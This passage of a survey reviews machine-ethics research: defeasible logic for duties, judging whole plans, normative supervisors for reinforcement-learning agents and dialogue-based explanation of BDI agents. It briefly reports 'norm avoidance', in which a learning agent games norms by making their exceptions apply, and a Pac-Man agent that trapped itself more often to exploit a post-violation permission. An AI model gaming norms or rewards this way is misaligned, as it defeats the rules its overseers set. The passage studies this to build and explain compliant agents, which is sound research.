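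The program derives that Charly is a mammal, but the defeater blocks it from deriving that Charly lives on dry land. It also does not derive that Charly lives somewhere else. For that, the designer would have to write "whales do not live on dry land" as a defeasible rule.

The ranking makes no difference in this example because no rule outranks the defeater. When an opposing rule applies, a rule's conclusion follows only if that rule, or another supporting the same conclusion, outranks the opposing one. So if a designer forgets to rank two conflicting rules, neither conclusion follows. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) describes a park where one rule forbids vehicles to enter and another requires emergency vehicles to enter. Until somebody ranks the rules, an ambulance has no duty either to enter or to stay out.

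### Agents with defeasible beliefs, intentions and obligations

Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo had already applied defeasible logic to whole agents in 2008. In their design, beliefs, intentions and obligations all come from defeasible rules, so new information can overturn any of them.

Suppose an agent normally intends to drive to work, believes radio reports of high pollution, and has an obligation not to drive when pollution is high. If the radio reports high pollution on Monday, the agent's intention and obligation conflict. In what Governatori and Rotolo call a social agent, obligations prevail over intentions, so the agent gives up its intention to drive. If the station then corrects its report, the agent drops both the belief and the obligation, and can intend to drive again.

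An agent that puts its obligations first may still break one. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) report in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* that Governatori and Rotolo proved that sometimes the only way to comply is to keep a situation from arising. For instance, if the pollution alert begins when the agent is halfway to work, the agent breaks the rule whether it drives on or turns back. To comply, it would have had to change its plan before setting out.

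These BDI agents exist only in theory. The other systems in this section are working programs or planning methods, but none is a BDI agent. Dennis and Perea del Olmo's program comes closest, because BDI languages have much in common with the logic programming it uses. It has no percepts, plans or intentions, but a BDI agent could use the program to work out what it ought to do.

### Proving that someone ought to do something

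Dennis and Perea del Olmo write ○(c, l) for "c ought to do l". They distinguish two statements that oppose it. Its complement, ¬○(c, l), means that c has no duty to do l. Its ought complement, ○(c, ¬l), means that c has a duty not to do l. If the original statement is q, they write its complement as ∼q and its ought complement as ∼ₒq.

The program attaches one of four tags to each conclusion:

| Tag | Meaning |
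|---|---|
| +Δq | facts and strict rules alone prove q |
| −Δq | facts and strict rules alone cannot prove q |
| +∂q | the program can prove q when it also uses defeasible rules |
| −∂q | the program cannot prove q even with defeasible rules |

The tag −∂q does not mean that q is false, since the program gives −∂ to both "Charly lives on dry land" and "Charly does not live on dry land".

Most ethical conclusions have the tag +∂. To get this tag, a statement must either already have +Δ or meet all four requirements below. R_sd[q] stands for the strict and defeasible rules that conclude q, R[∼q] for all rules that conclude the complement of q, including defeaters, and A(r) for the conditions of rule r.

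| In symbols | In words |
|---|---|
| ∃r ∈ R_sd[q] such that ∀a ∈ A(r), +∂a | some rule concludes q, and the program can prove all that rule's conditions |
| −Δ∼q | facts and strict rules do not prove the complement |
| ∀s ∈ R[∼q], either ∃a ∈ A(s) with −∂a, or ∃t ∈ R_sd[q] with t > s and ∀a ∈ A(t), +∂a | every rule for the complement either does not apply or loses to a higher-ranked rule for q that does apply |
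| the same for every s ∈ R[∼ₒq] | every rule for the ought complement also fails to apply or loses |

The first condition in the published definition has R_sd[1], evidently a misprint for R_sd[q]. The rule that defeats an opposing rule need not be the one that supplied the original argument. Several rules can support the same conclusion, and each may defeat a different opposing rule.

The last condition is Dennis and Perea del Olmo's addition to Antoniou's logic. Without it, the program could derive both that a doctor ought to treat a patient and that the doctor ought not to, because neither statement is the negation of the other. The two authors expect the condition to rule out such pairs but leave the formal proof for later.

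Read literally, the condition also mishandles optional actions. If going is optional, "you have no duty to go" and "you have no duty to stay away" are both true, but the condition makes them block each other unless one outranks the other. Governatori and colleagues avoid this in their own logic, where permission to do something never conflicts with permission not to do it.

Dennis and Perea del Olmo wrote their program in Prolog, a language in which the programmer supplies facts and rules and the computer searches for proofs. The definitions translate almost line by line. One clause makes a statement definitely provable if it is a fact. Another makes it definitely provable if it is the conclusion of a strict rule whose conditions are all definitely provable. The program also returns the rules it used, which helps people to follow the proof. A user can leave a blank in a query:

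provable(defeasible, ought(msc, X), D)

This query searches for something, X, that Ms C. ought to do, together with its derivation, D. The user can list all her duties by rejecting each answer in turn.

### Two people and the Covid-19 rules

Dennis and Perea del Olmo's simpler case has seven rules:

| Rule | Type | Outranks |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone ought to get vaccinated | defeasible | – |
| Everyone ought to wear a face mask | defeasible | – |
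| People with a medical reason against the vaccine have no duty to get vaccinated | defeasible | the vaccination rule |
| People with a mask exemption have no duty to wear a mask | defeasible | the mask rule |
| Unvaccinated people ought not to go to work | defeasible | – |
| Unvaccinated people ought not to go to the pub | defeasible | – |
| Key workers have no duty to stay away from work | defeater | the work rule |

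Neither Ms C. nor Ms L. has had the vaccine. Ms C. is a key worker and has a medical reason not to get it. The program derives that both ought to wear a mask and stay away from the pub, and that Ms L. ought also to get vaccinated and stay away from work.

The two women's cases differ on going to work because of the defeater. The program can prove the condition of the rule against going to work for both women, but only Ms C. is a key worker. The defeater therefore applies to her, and no rule outranks it. It doesn't apply to Ms L., so she still has a duty to stay at home.

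Dennis and Perea del Olmo argue that stakeholders will find such rules easier to understand, because no rule has to begin with a long list of people it doesn't apply to. The rules are also easier to update when official guidance changes every few weeks. If a government exempted people who had recently recovered from the disease, for example, the designer could add one rule and leave the other seven unchanged.

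The drawback is that a reader can no longer tell from the rule about work who has to stay at home, because the exceptions are elsewhere. This isn't a problem with seven rules, but it could be with several hundred. The derivations help only to a limited extent, since the query returns one for each duty that holds and none for a duty that no longer holds.

### Mrs A. refuses treatment

The other case comes from a discussion of nursing ethics. Mrs A. is 88 and lives alone, and her only relative is a daughter in the same city. Her haemoglobin has fallen from 12 to 4 in six months. She might be bleeding in her stomach, which would kill her without treatment, and treatment has to begin with an examination. Mrs A. refuses both. A competent patient has the right to refuse, but anaemia this severe can affect judgement.

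Dennis and Perea del Olmo wrote eleven defeasible rules and one defeater. One chain of rules leads from low haemoglobin to anaemia, then to stomach bleeding, then to death, and then to a duty to treat. If the doctor ought to treat Mrs A., the doctor ought to examine her, and each of these duties creates a duty to obtain consent. A separate chain leads from anaemia to the conclusion that Mrs A. is not in her right mind, and then to a duty to consult her next of kin. The defeater counts against treating a patient who refuses, and it outranks the rule that requires treatment.

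They tried three versions of the facts. The last column gives the result of applying the published rules and conditions by hand.

| Facts | Duties reported | Duties worked out by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Low haemoglobin and anaemia | obtain consent, examine, treat, consult next of kin | the same |
| The same, and Mrs A. has refused treatment | the same four | consult next of kin |
| The same, and she has a living will | none | none |

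The published rules do not produce the reported result for the version where Mrs A. refuses without a living will. Her refusal is a fact, so it is beyond dispute and the defeater applies. The only rule that requires treatment ranks below the defeater, so the duty to treat fails. The duty to examine her depends on the duty to treat, and the duty to obtain consent depends on both, so these duties also fail. Only the duty to consult her next of kin remains, because it depends on her state of mind.

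Dennis and Perea del Olmo evidently intended that doubts about Mrs A.'s capacity would cancel her refusal. They included a rule that someone who is not in their right mind does not refuse consent, and ranked it above the defeater. But her refusal is given as a fact, and a defeasible rule cannot overturn a fact. The ranking has no effect either, because it matters only when two rules reach contradictory conclusions, and "Mrs A. does not refuse" does not contradict "the doctor ought not to treat her".

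A small change would give the reported result. The program could treat only Mrs A.'s saying no as a fact and use a defeasible rule that people who say no are refusing consent. The rule about her state of mind would block that inference, so the defeater would no longer apply and all four duties would apply again. If she had a living will, her refusal would still count. The Prolog program may already encode the refusal in a similar way, which would explain the result.

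Under the published rules, the doctor should talk to Mrs A's daughter and has no duty to treat Mrs A, but the reported result is that the doctor ought to treat her despite her refusal. Both results depend on a rule that anaemic patients are normally not in their right mind, which is much stronger than the medical point that anaemia can affect judgement. With the corrected encoding, any anaemic patient's refusal would lapse unless the patient had a living will.

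The rule about living wills is also odd because it treats the document as evidence that Mrs A. is competent now, whereas people write living wills for a time when they may not be competent. A better rule would give force to what she wrote whether or not she is competent now.

### Order, means and priorities

Dennis and Perea del Olmo were dissatisfied with parts of the case. When Mrs A. has not refused, the program recommends obtaining her consent and examining her, but its output neither puts consent first nor makes the examination depend on her answer. They considered making consent a condition of the duty to examine, but another rule would then have had to create the duty to ask for consent. This seems backwards, since doctors ask for consent because they have a reason to examine. A referee pointed out that the rules could refer to points in time, but this would make them harder for stakeholders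 to follow.

The logic also cannot reason from ends to means. When Dennis and Perea del Olmo tried to formalise the debate about vaccine passports, they encoded the claims that a government ought to enable international travel and that vaccine passports would enable it. The program could not infer that the government ought to introduce them. They suggest that it should be able to infer ○(P, X) from ○(P, Y) and X → Y. That inference alone would also oblige the government to abolish all border checks, since doing so would enable travel too. A program would need a way to choose between means, including by weighing their other effects.

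The conclusions are only as ethical as the rules and priorities. In *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024) explain that designers of multi-agent systems often set priorities by general policy, preferring the most specific rule, the most recent one or the one from the highest authority. If the most recent rule has priority, and your sister said weeks ago not to help her cook but now asks for help with the vegetables, the new request takes priority. Olson and colleagues also show that some apparent conflicts can be resolved without priorities. "You must cook on Monday" does not conflict with "helping to cook is optional", because you can do your duty by cooking alone.

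Dennis and Perea del Olmo suggest learning priorities from cases on which ethicists agree, as GenEth did. Similarly, Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, learn numerical weights from cases with known verdicts. Their program searches for weights that reproduce those verdicts by repeatedly varying the most successful sets of weights. It can then apply the weights it finds to new cases.

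If reasons have weights, a promise to eat a cake yourself may lose to a hungry child's need for it but still count, and together with other reasons it might win. Dennis and Perea del Olmo's logic instead uses a superiority relation, under which any number of lower-ranked rules lose to a single higher one. Past cases can also enter the reasoning directly. *Defeasible Case-Based Reasoning in Ethics* treats them as sources of arguments that other considerations may defeat, unlike legal precedents, which can dictate a verdict.

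### Judging a whole plan

The trouble with consent and examination arises because the program judges each action separately. A utilitarian who judged this way could never accept a loss now for a larger gain later. In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel worked out how to judge a whole sequence of actions. Their plans, unlike a BDI agent's, come from planning software, which assembles a sequence of actions to reach a goal. The designer assigns a utility to each action and to each fact that may be true at the end.

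They defined six principles and applied them to the trolley case, in which a bystander can divert a trolley that would otherwise kill five people, and to a variant in which the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path.

| Principle | A plan is permissible if | Divert? | Push? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | none of its actions is bad in itself | yes | no |
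| Utilitarian | no other reachable outcome has a higher total utility | yes | yes |
| Do no harm | every harm at the end would still be there whichever actions one left out | no | no |
| Asimovian | no other plan would have avoided any of the harms at the end | no | no |
| No harm as a means | no harm at the end helps to achieve the goal | yes | no |
| Double effect | it passes the deontological and "no harm as a means" tests, the goals include something good and nothing bad, and the outcome is good on balance | yes | no |

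The Asimovian principle also forbids doing nothing, so in both cases it leaves the bystander with no permissible plan.

Leaving out one action at a time can miss what a plan causes. Suppose a plan switches on a lamp and lights a candle so that someone can see an object. The object is still visible if only the lamp or only the candle is left out. One has to remove the light from both to discover that lighting the room was a means to seeing the object. A checker may therefore have to consider every combination of actions or effects. A plan with 10 actions has 1,024 combinations of actions, and one with 30 has more than a billion.

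Lindner and colleagues proved that this difficulty is inherent in the principles. A program can check the deontological principle in one pass through the plan. Checking the do-no-harm, "no harm as a means" and double-effect principles is co-NP-complete, so no fast general method is known. Checking the utilitarian and Asimovian principles requires considering what every other possible plan could achieve, which makes it PSPACE-complete, a class of problems thought to be harder still.

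These principles would not solve Mrs A.'s problem by themselves. The consequences they cover are those in the final state, which would be the same whether the doctor asked for consent before or after the examination. The designer would have to add a fact such as "examined without consent", which becomes true if the examination comes first and then stays true. Lindner and colleagues leave such additions to the designer.

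### Answer set programming

Answer set programming is another way to reason with exceptions. The programmer describes a problem in logical rules, and a solver finds the sets of statements that satisfy them. Dennis and Perea del Olmo consider it more powerful than their Prolog approach. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, used it to separate four questions: what happens, what causes what, which outcomes are good and which actions are right. Under most of their principles, an action is permissible unless the program can prove that it isn't. In their example, a doctor chooses between treatments that would cure 15, 30 or 50 patients in every hundred and kill 20, 25 or 30. Thirty of the 50 cures would need organs from the patients who died. If only cures and deaths count, act utilitarianism chooses the treatment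 with 50 cures, while double effect permits only the one with 30. If the doctor instead counts every patient whose right to life is respected, including those whose condition doesn't change, the totals become 60, 50 and 40, and act utilitarianism chooses the treatment with 15 cures. A designer can change one part and see how the result changes. Berreby and colleagues left modelling agents' desires for later, so theirs is not a BDI agent. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) applies answer set programming to the standard puzzles about duty, using constraints that a solution may break for a penalty.

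Their version of Kant's principle needs more work. It forbids any action that affects someone in a way that was not its aim, and the program counts patients as affected even when a treatment leaves them unchanged. A treatment that cured 99 patients and did nothing for the hundredth would therefore be impermissible.

### A supervisor for a learning agent

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Its learned policy gives a preferred action for each situation but contains no explicit beliefs, goals or plans. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues put a governor in front of such a policy in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Their normative supervisor uses a defeasible logic of obligations that Governatori helped develop. The supervisor keeps the norms outside the policy, so a designer can change them without retraining the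 agent.

They tested it on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player's character collects food in a maze and loses if a ghost catches it. After Pac-Man eats a "power pellet", the ghosts become scared and it can eat them for 200 points each. The team added a "vegan" norm that forbids eating ghosts. At each move:

1. The agent sends the supervisor its position, the ghosts' positions and the moves available.
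2. The supervisor turns this information and the norms into facts and rules.
3. A theorem prover called SPINdle works out which moves the norms forbid.
4. The supervisor removes those moves, and the policy picks the best of the rest.
5. If no move is left, the supervisor selects the least bad one.

None of the moves is called "eat a ghost", so the supervisor also needs rules about what counts as eating one. If a scared ghost is within reach to the north, for example, it uses this rule, in which O means "it is obligatory that":

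scared(ghost), inNorthRange(ghost), O(¬eat) ⇒ O(¬North)

Because the ghost may be about to move away, this sometimes forbids a harmless move. The team preferred to err on that side.

To find the least bad move, the supervisor assumes each move in turn is obligatory and subtracts the number of norms defeated under that assumption from the number applied. This gives every norm the same weight, which is good enough in a game with one kind of violation. Elsewhere it could lead the supervisor to break one grave norm rather than two trivial ones, the opposite of what ETHAN would choose.

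The table shows results for a policy that had learned to hunt ghosts. The first two rows come from the original tests, and the other rows come from larger tests in 2022.

| Norms | Games | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100 | 87% | 1,504 | 1.70 |
| eat no ghosts | 100 | 92% | 1,212 | 0 |
| eat no ghosts | 1,000 | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.043 |
| eat no blue ghosts | 1,000 | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0 blue, 0.79 orange |
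| eat no ghosts, and avoid power pellets | 1,000 | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |
| eat no ghosts, and avoid whole areas around power pellets | 1,000 | 0% | −175 | 0 |

The supervisor almost eliminated ghost-eating without making Pac-Man lose more often. The prover was fast enough for play, taking 1.1 milliseconds on average when a permitted move existed. When no move was permitted, finding the least bad one took about 46 milliseconds.

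The few remaining violations under the vegan norm occurred when scared ghosts cut off every permitted move. Governatori and Rotolo had described this kind of situation, where the agent needed to act earlier. The supervisor records each violation, and the team used these records to write norms that steer Pac-Man away from dangerous places. In small tests of the rule against eating blue ghosts, adding these norms removed the last violations.

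The same remedy can also keep Pac-Man from winning, as the last two rows show. Forbidding whole areas puts some of the food out of reach, so Pac-Man cannot win. Pac-Man can still win if it has to avoid only the power pellets, but it lost most of those games, partly because its policy does not account for the new norm. The policy keeps ranking a forbidden move highest, the supervisor keeps removing that move, and the next-best option may be to stand still until a ghost arrives.

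### Permissions, fallback duties and agents that exploit them

The supervisor uses defeaters to express permissions. Governatori and colleagues explain why with the example of a sign that permits U-turns at traffic lights. If a designer writes the sign as an obligation that outranks the general ban, drivers who see it have a duty to make a U-turn, whereas a defeater only lifts the ban.

Their logic also covers duties that begin when someone breaks another duty. They write

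Invoice ⇒ PayBy7Days ⊗ Pay5%Interest ⊗ Pay10%Interest

to mean that a customer must pay within seven days or, failing that, pay 5% interest and, failing that, 10%. A customer who ends up paying the 10% has still complied with the contract. Neufeld and colleagues tried a fallback duty in Pac-Man: if it has to eat a ghost, it must do so while standing still.

Another experiment added a permission that took effect after a violation. Once Pac-Man had eaten one ghost, it could eat as many as it liked for the rest of the game. Over 1,000 games, it broke the norm 55 times and ate 97 ghosts, compared with about 43 ghosts under the plain vegan norm. The extra ghosts are unsurprising, but violations also increased. The supervisor still allowed a first ghost only when Pac-Man had no permitted move. But a first violation now led to more points, and the policy learned from those points, so Pac-Man got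 itself trapped more often.

Neufeld and colleagues concluded that the norms should influence learning as well as the final choice of action. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld (2022) used the supervisor during training to decide when to punish the agent, and found that this worked whatever the size of the punishment. In *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, published the same year, Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni still described the effective and efficient use of defeasible logic in learning agents as an open problem. Neufeld (2024) later refined the training methods in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*.

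*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) then adapted an existing technique, the restraining bolt, which gives a learning agent extra rewards for satisfying formal rules. Rewards work badly for conditional norms. A car that earns a reward whenever it satisfies "if there are pedestrians at the crossing, stop" also earns one when there are no pedestrians, so it may learn to dawdle on empty roads. The adapted version penalises violations instead.

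Their next version lets the designer rank the norms and calculates how large each penalty must be. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) describes their proof that, when the norms do not conflict, an agent that learns the optimal policy breaks them as little as possible. In one test, the agent had to avoid dangerous areas but also reach a market by a deadline, and meeting the deadline ranked higher. It crossed a dangerous area once, because it had no other way to reach the market, and passed up a second crossing that would have earned it more reward. The guarantee depends on the agent finding the optimal policy, which is hard to ensure outside small test worlds.

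Conflicts between norms are still difficult for other approaches. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) uses a logic designed for uncertain outcomes to impose obligations on a learning agent, but does not yet handle conflicting norms.

In 2026 Benoît Alcaraz's thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, returned to explicit reasoning about exceptions. In his design, advisers that represent different stakeholders supervise a learning agent. The advisers exchange arguments about whether a norm applies, including reasons for an exception and reasons to reject that exception. Because such reasons are laborious to write by hand, Alcaraz also developed an algorithm that extracts them from data.

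The thesis identifies a danger it calls norm avoidance, in which a learning agent games the norms much as other agents game their rewards. In some of Alcaraz's tests, the agent itself can bring about the condition that defeats a norm. Defeasible rules are particularly vulnerable because every exception gives a learning agent a reason to make it apply. Under the Covid-19 rules, an agent that wanted to go to work could get itself classified as a key worker. The program would then correctly conclude that the agent had no duty to stay at home.

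## Explaining an agent's behaviour through dialogue, 2021 to 2026

The defeasible-logic program for the Covid-19 rules can print the derivation of each duty, and the humanoid robot of 2019 logged every comparison it made. But someone who objects to one decision may want to know only why the agent didn't do what they expected, not read the whole record. Dennis and Oren (2021) proposed in *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue* that the agent and the person question each other about the same run until they find where their accounts of it differ. Dennis and Oren (2022) is a fuller journal version with the same title. Other researchers have since built tools that explain BDI agents by their preferences, by contrast with an alternative, or in ordinary English.

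### Why a readable program is hard to explain

Dennis and Oren found that BDI agents are not easy to explain, although BDI researchers have long claimed they would be because beliefs, desires and intentions are everyday ideas. Following an agent's plans and beliefs takes about as much effort as debugging any other program. A high-level plan sets goals for lower-level plans, which set further goals, and the plans at the bottom are often too detailed to mean much to anyone but a programmer. Some beliefs describe nothing in the world, since a programmer may have one plan add a placeholder belief only so that another plan will run next.

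When people explain themselves, they leave out what the listener already knows, and the listener's questions steer them to the part that needs explaining. Dennis and Oren wanted an agent to explain its behaviour in the same way. They treat most explanations as corrections, given to a person who is puzzled because they have a mistaken or incomplete picture of what the agent perceived or how its program works.

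### SimpleBDI

Dennis and Oren defined a small language called SimpleBDI to keep the mathematics manageable. Each plan has a guard, a list of beliefs to add or remove, at most one action, and a priority. If several guards hold, the agent takes the plan with the highest priority and breaks ties at random. Perceiving, selecting a plan and executing it each count as one time step.

Their main example is a rover that has to drive to a waypoint, drive on to a second location and drill there.

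| Plan | Priority | Guard | Changes to beliefs | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | has a message to take a sample | drop the message, add the goal of reaching the location | none |
| 2 | 4 | has that goal, is at the start, terrain is safe | now at the waypoint, no longer at the start | first drive |
| 3 | 2 | has that goal, is at the waypoint, terrain is safe | now at the location, swap the goal for one of taking a sample | second drive |
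| 4 | 1 | is at the location, has the goal of taking a sample | drop the goal | drill |

SimpleBDI has no separate goals, so the rover stores its goals as beliefs. Its plans also cannot contain several actions, so a programmer has to split a longer plan and link the pieces with placeholder beliefs. Dennis and Oren argue that most programs in richer languages, such as Jason, could be translated in this way. They concede that the translated programs would be longer and harder to understand, and that making the resulting dialogues clear to a user would take real work.

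### From an action back to its cause

Each participant starts with a trace, a step-by-step account of what they think happened during the run, and the two traces may differ. Each also keeps one record of what the other has asserted and another of what the other has ruled out, both empty at the start. The dialogue opens with a question about an action, and the rules limit what may follow.

| After this move | The other participant may |
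|---|---|
| asking why an action did not happen | state that it did happen, or ask why anyone expected it |
| asking why an action happened | state that it did not, or name the plan that produced it |
| naming a plan | accept it, ask why the agent selected it, name a different plan, or state that they know of no such plan |
| naming a second, rival plan | do any of these except name a third plan, or claim precedence for one of the two |
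| asking why the agent selected a plan | state the beliefs in its guard, and when each one held |
| stating that a belief held | accept it, ask why, or state that it did not hold |
| stating that a belief did not hold | accept this, or ask why |
| asking why a belief did or did not hold | name the percept, or the earlier plan, that added or removed it |

The questions therefore run backwards in time, from an action to a plan, from the plan to its beliefs, and from each belief to a percept or an earlier plan. A percept ends that line of questioning because it came from outside the program, which contains no further reason for it. Three moves can reveal the source of a disagreement, by showing that one participant does not know of a plan, that the two rank the plans differently, or that one received a percept the other did not. A dialogue can also end at once if the participants disagree about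 whether the action took place.

In Dennis and Oren's rover dialogue, the human asks why the rover did not make its second drive at time 17. The rover asks why it should have. The human names plan 3, and the rover asks why that plan would have been selected, so the human goes through the plan's guard.

| Belief in the guard | Human's trace | Rover's trace |
|---|---|---|
| is at the waypoint | held from time 14 | the same |
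| has the goal of reaching the location | held from time 11 | the same |
| terrain is safe | held from time 6 | stopped holding at time 15 |

The human asks why the third belief stopped holding, and the rover answers that it perceived unsafe terrain at time 15. After twelve moves, the human knows that the program worked as expected and that the difference came from what the rover sensed. The dialogue cannot show whether the terrain was actually unsafe.

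The rover's belief that it was at the waypoint could have been false, because Plan 2 adds that belief when the rover sets off, without waiting for a sensor to confirm its arrival. If the rover had become stuck in loose sand on the way, both participants would still have agreed that it was at the waypoint and would have had no reason to question this.

### Two inspections of equal priority

The other published dialogue is about a robot that makes daily rounds of a site such as a nuclear waste store. The robot has one plan for inspecting the walls and another for inspecting the barrels. Both inspections are due and both plans have priority 2. The robot inspects the barrels, and the human asks why it did not inspect the wall. The human and the robot each name the plan they think applied, and the human then claims that the wall plan has precedence.

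The dialogue ends there. The robot can now work out that the human is wrong about the priorities, but the human has learned only that the robot selected the barrel plan. Dennis and Oren say that telling the human the rest would be easy, but they leave that step outside the dialogue. The step matters more than they suggest, because it gives the human the explanation they asked for.

The dialogue also has no move for saying that the robot inspected the barrels because it picked at random between tied plans. Suppose both participants know that the plans are tied, but their traces record different random choices. Under the rules, either can claim precedence for a plan of equal priority, and the listener then records that plan as ranking higher. The different choices would then be attributed to a difference in priorities that does not exist. This could not happen in the 2021 version, which ranked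 all plans in a strict order.

### What Dennis and Oren proved

They considered each move in turn and proved that a participant always has a permitted reply to an open question. For example, if a participant's trace contains a selected plan, it must also contain the beliefs that satisfied the plan's guard, so the participant can always state them. If the trace contains a belief, a percept or an earlier plan must have put it there.

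They also proved that every dialogue ends, because each reply either settles a question or leads, within a few moves, to an earlier time, and time starts at 0.

The length of a dialogue is at most of the order

O(gTk)

where g is the number of beliefs in a plan's guard, T is the number of time steps and k is the number of plans. Nobody may repeat a move. The participants can therefore name at most k plans at each of T moments, and each plan can raise questions about at most g beliefs. For the rover, this gives 3 × 17 × 4 = 204. The notation ignores constant factors, so 204 isn't an exact ceiling, but it is far above the twelve moves that the published dialogue needed. The useful part of the result is that doubling the number of plans only doubles the bound.

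The most important result is that if two participants disagree about which action the agent took at some moment, there is a dialogue that ends with an unknown plan, a claim of precedence or a percept. At least one of them can then identify the cause of the disagreement by comparing their own trace with what the other has asserted. Except when plans are tied, this is what a puzzled user needs. However, the proof is about two traces and does not show whether a person would understand the answer.

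### Asking only about disagreements

The basic rules permit many pointless questions. When the human stated that the rover was at the waypoint, the rover could have asked why, even though its own trace showed the same thing, and then kept asking about earlier events, back through the first drive to the original message. Dennis and Oren admit that many of their dialogues contained such digressions. They chose the two they published from a large number because those two made intuitive sense.

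They therefore added a strategy. Participants may ask why something happened only if it conflicts with their own trace: an action they did not expect, a plan they think the agent did not select, or a belief they think it did not hold. They must ask such a question whenever they can, choosing at random if there are several. Dennis and Oren proved that a reply is still always possible under these conditions. The strategy suits someone who has noticed something odd, but an inspector who wants to confirm that a whole run went as expected would need a different one, which Dennis and Oren leave for later.

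The remaining limits are serious for any system meant for people to use. Both speakers in these dialogues were programs, including the one labelled "human", and they exchanged lines of code rather than sentences. Dennis and Oren also assume that both participants apply the rules of SimpleBDI without error. A real person might know that the terrain was unsafe, forget that plan 3 requires safe terrain, and insist that the rover should have driven on. If asked to justify this, they would have to assert a belief that their own trace contradicts, so the guarantee of a permitted reply would fail.

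One run of the dialogue may also reveal only one disagreement. A person who is wrong about both a percept and a priority may need to correct the first mistake and run the dialogue again to find the second. The method does not cover how they should revise their understanding between runs.

The closest evidence that such exchanges help people comes from outside BDI programming. In *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (2023), people had to work out why a home robot called Roomie seemed to be disconnected from the internet. Of 100 recruits, 97 finished, and those who could ask the system several questions understood the problem better and were more satisfied.

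### When the disputed priority is ethical

None of Dennis and Oren's examples involves an ethical choice, but their method applies to one without any change. The following case is invented as an illustration. A care robot finds that a resident has fallen. She is conscious and asks it not to tell her family. Two plans apply:

| Plan | Priority | Guard | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | 3 | resident has fallen, daughter can be reached | phone the daughter |
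| Keep private | 2 | resident has fallen, resident has asked for privacy | help her up and phone nobody |

The robot phones the daughter at time 6, and the resident asks why. The robot answers that it selected the "inform" plan at time 5. The resident says it should have selected "keep private". The robot replies that "inform" has precedence, and the dialogue ends.

This helps her because she might otherwise have suspected that the robot had not heard her request and needed a better microphone. She now knows that it ranks priorities differently from how she would, and that she should raise this with whoever set them.

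She has not learned why informing her daughter should take priority over her own wishes. If the designer had swapped the two numbers, the robot would have kept quiet. The daughter might then have asked why nobody phoned her, and that dialogue would have ended with the precedence of "keep private". The method can explain the robot's behaviour equally well under either ranking, so a successful explanation is not evidence that the ranking is right.

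The rules also provide no way to ask why "inform" has priority 3. A trace contains the event behind every belief, but the priorities were set before the run began. A designer could extend the dialogue by a step or two so that a robot built as an ETHAN agent, for instance, could add that keeping quiet risks harm to a person, that phoning breaches privacy, and that its ethical policy treats the risk of harm as more serious. The resident could then object that she was not hurt, which would move the argument to the facts. If she accepted the facts and still objected, a person would have to defend the policy, perhaps by pointing out that she had agreed to emergency calls when the robot was installed.

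### Beliefs, desires and valuings

A preference can also be part of the explanation from the start. *Why Bad Coffee?*, by Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, builds on the psychologist Bertram Malle's work on how people explain their own actions. Malle found that people give three kinds of reason: beliefs, desires and what he called valuings, which express a liking or dislike for an action or its outcome. BDI agents already have beliefs and desires. Winikoff and colleagues added valuings by attaching the effects of each option to the agent's plans, as Cranefield and colleagues had done for the meal robot.

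Their example is Jo, an academic who is visiting another university and needs coffee. The kitchen has free but bad coffee and requires a staff card. A colleague called Ann has a good machine, but only if she is in her office. A shop sells very good coffee for money. To explain a choice between such options, the program collects:

- the condition that made the chosen option possible;
- the conditions that ruled out any unavailable options;
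- the agent's preference for the chosen option over those that were available.

If Ann is out and Jo goes to the shop, the explanation is that he had money, Ann was not in her office, and he prefers the shop's coffee to the kitchen's in this situation. The program can also add the goal behind the action, a later step the action prepared for (which the researchers call a link), and any option the agent tried without success.

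In the first survey, 109 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk ranked five explanations of one of Jo's choices. They preferred an explanation that compared the chosen coffee with the alternatives, for example as better than the kitchen's and cheaper than the shop's, and one that combined a vague valuing, that this was the best coffee available, with beliefs, such as that Jo had no money. The vague valuing alone generally ranked last, but it did better when Jo had gone to the shop, a case in which it was informative.

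Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, reported a second survey, about a phone assistant that unexpectedly buys its user a bus ticket home. They recruited respondents through business lectures, emails to students and social media, and analysed trust in the assistant for 74 of them. Explanations that included a valuing had about eleven times the odds of being preferred. Including beliefs multiplied the odds by 2.3 and including desires by 1.7, while including links cut them to less than a third.

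The evidence about links is weak, because only one of the five explanations contained a link and it was also the longest. However, people's favourite explanation combined beliefs with a valuing, and they ranked it above shorter ones that gave only one or the other, so they did not dislike explanations just for being longer.

Both surveys show that people want to hear what the agent preferred. That is encouraging for ethical agents, since disputes about their behaviour are often about preferences. But the surveys asked which explanations people liked and found acceptable, and the preferences were about taste, cost and travel time. "I preferred informing your daughter to keeping your secret" has the same form as "I preferred good coffee to cheap coffee", but a listener might easily understand the first explanation and still think the preference wrong.

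### Why this and not that?

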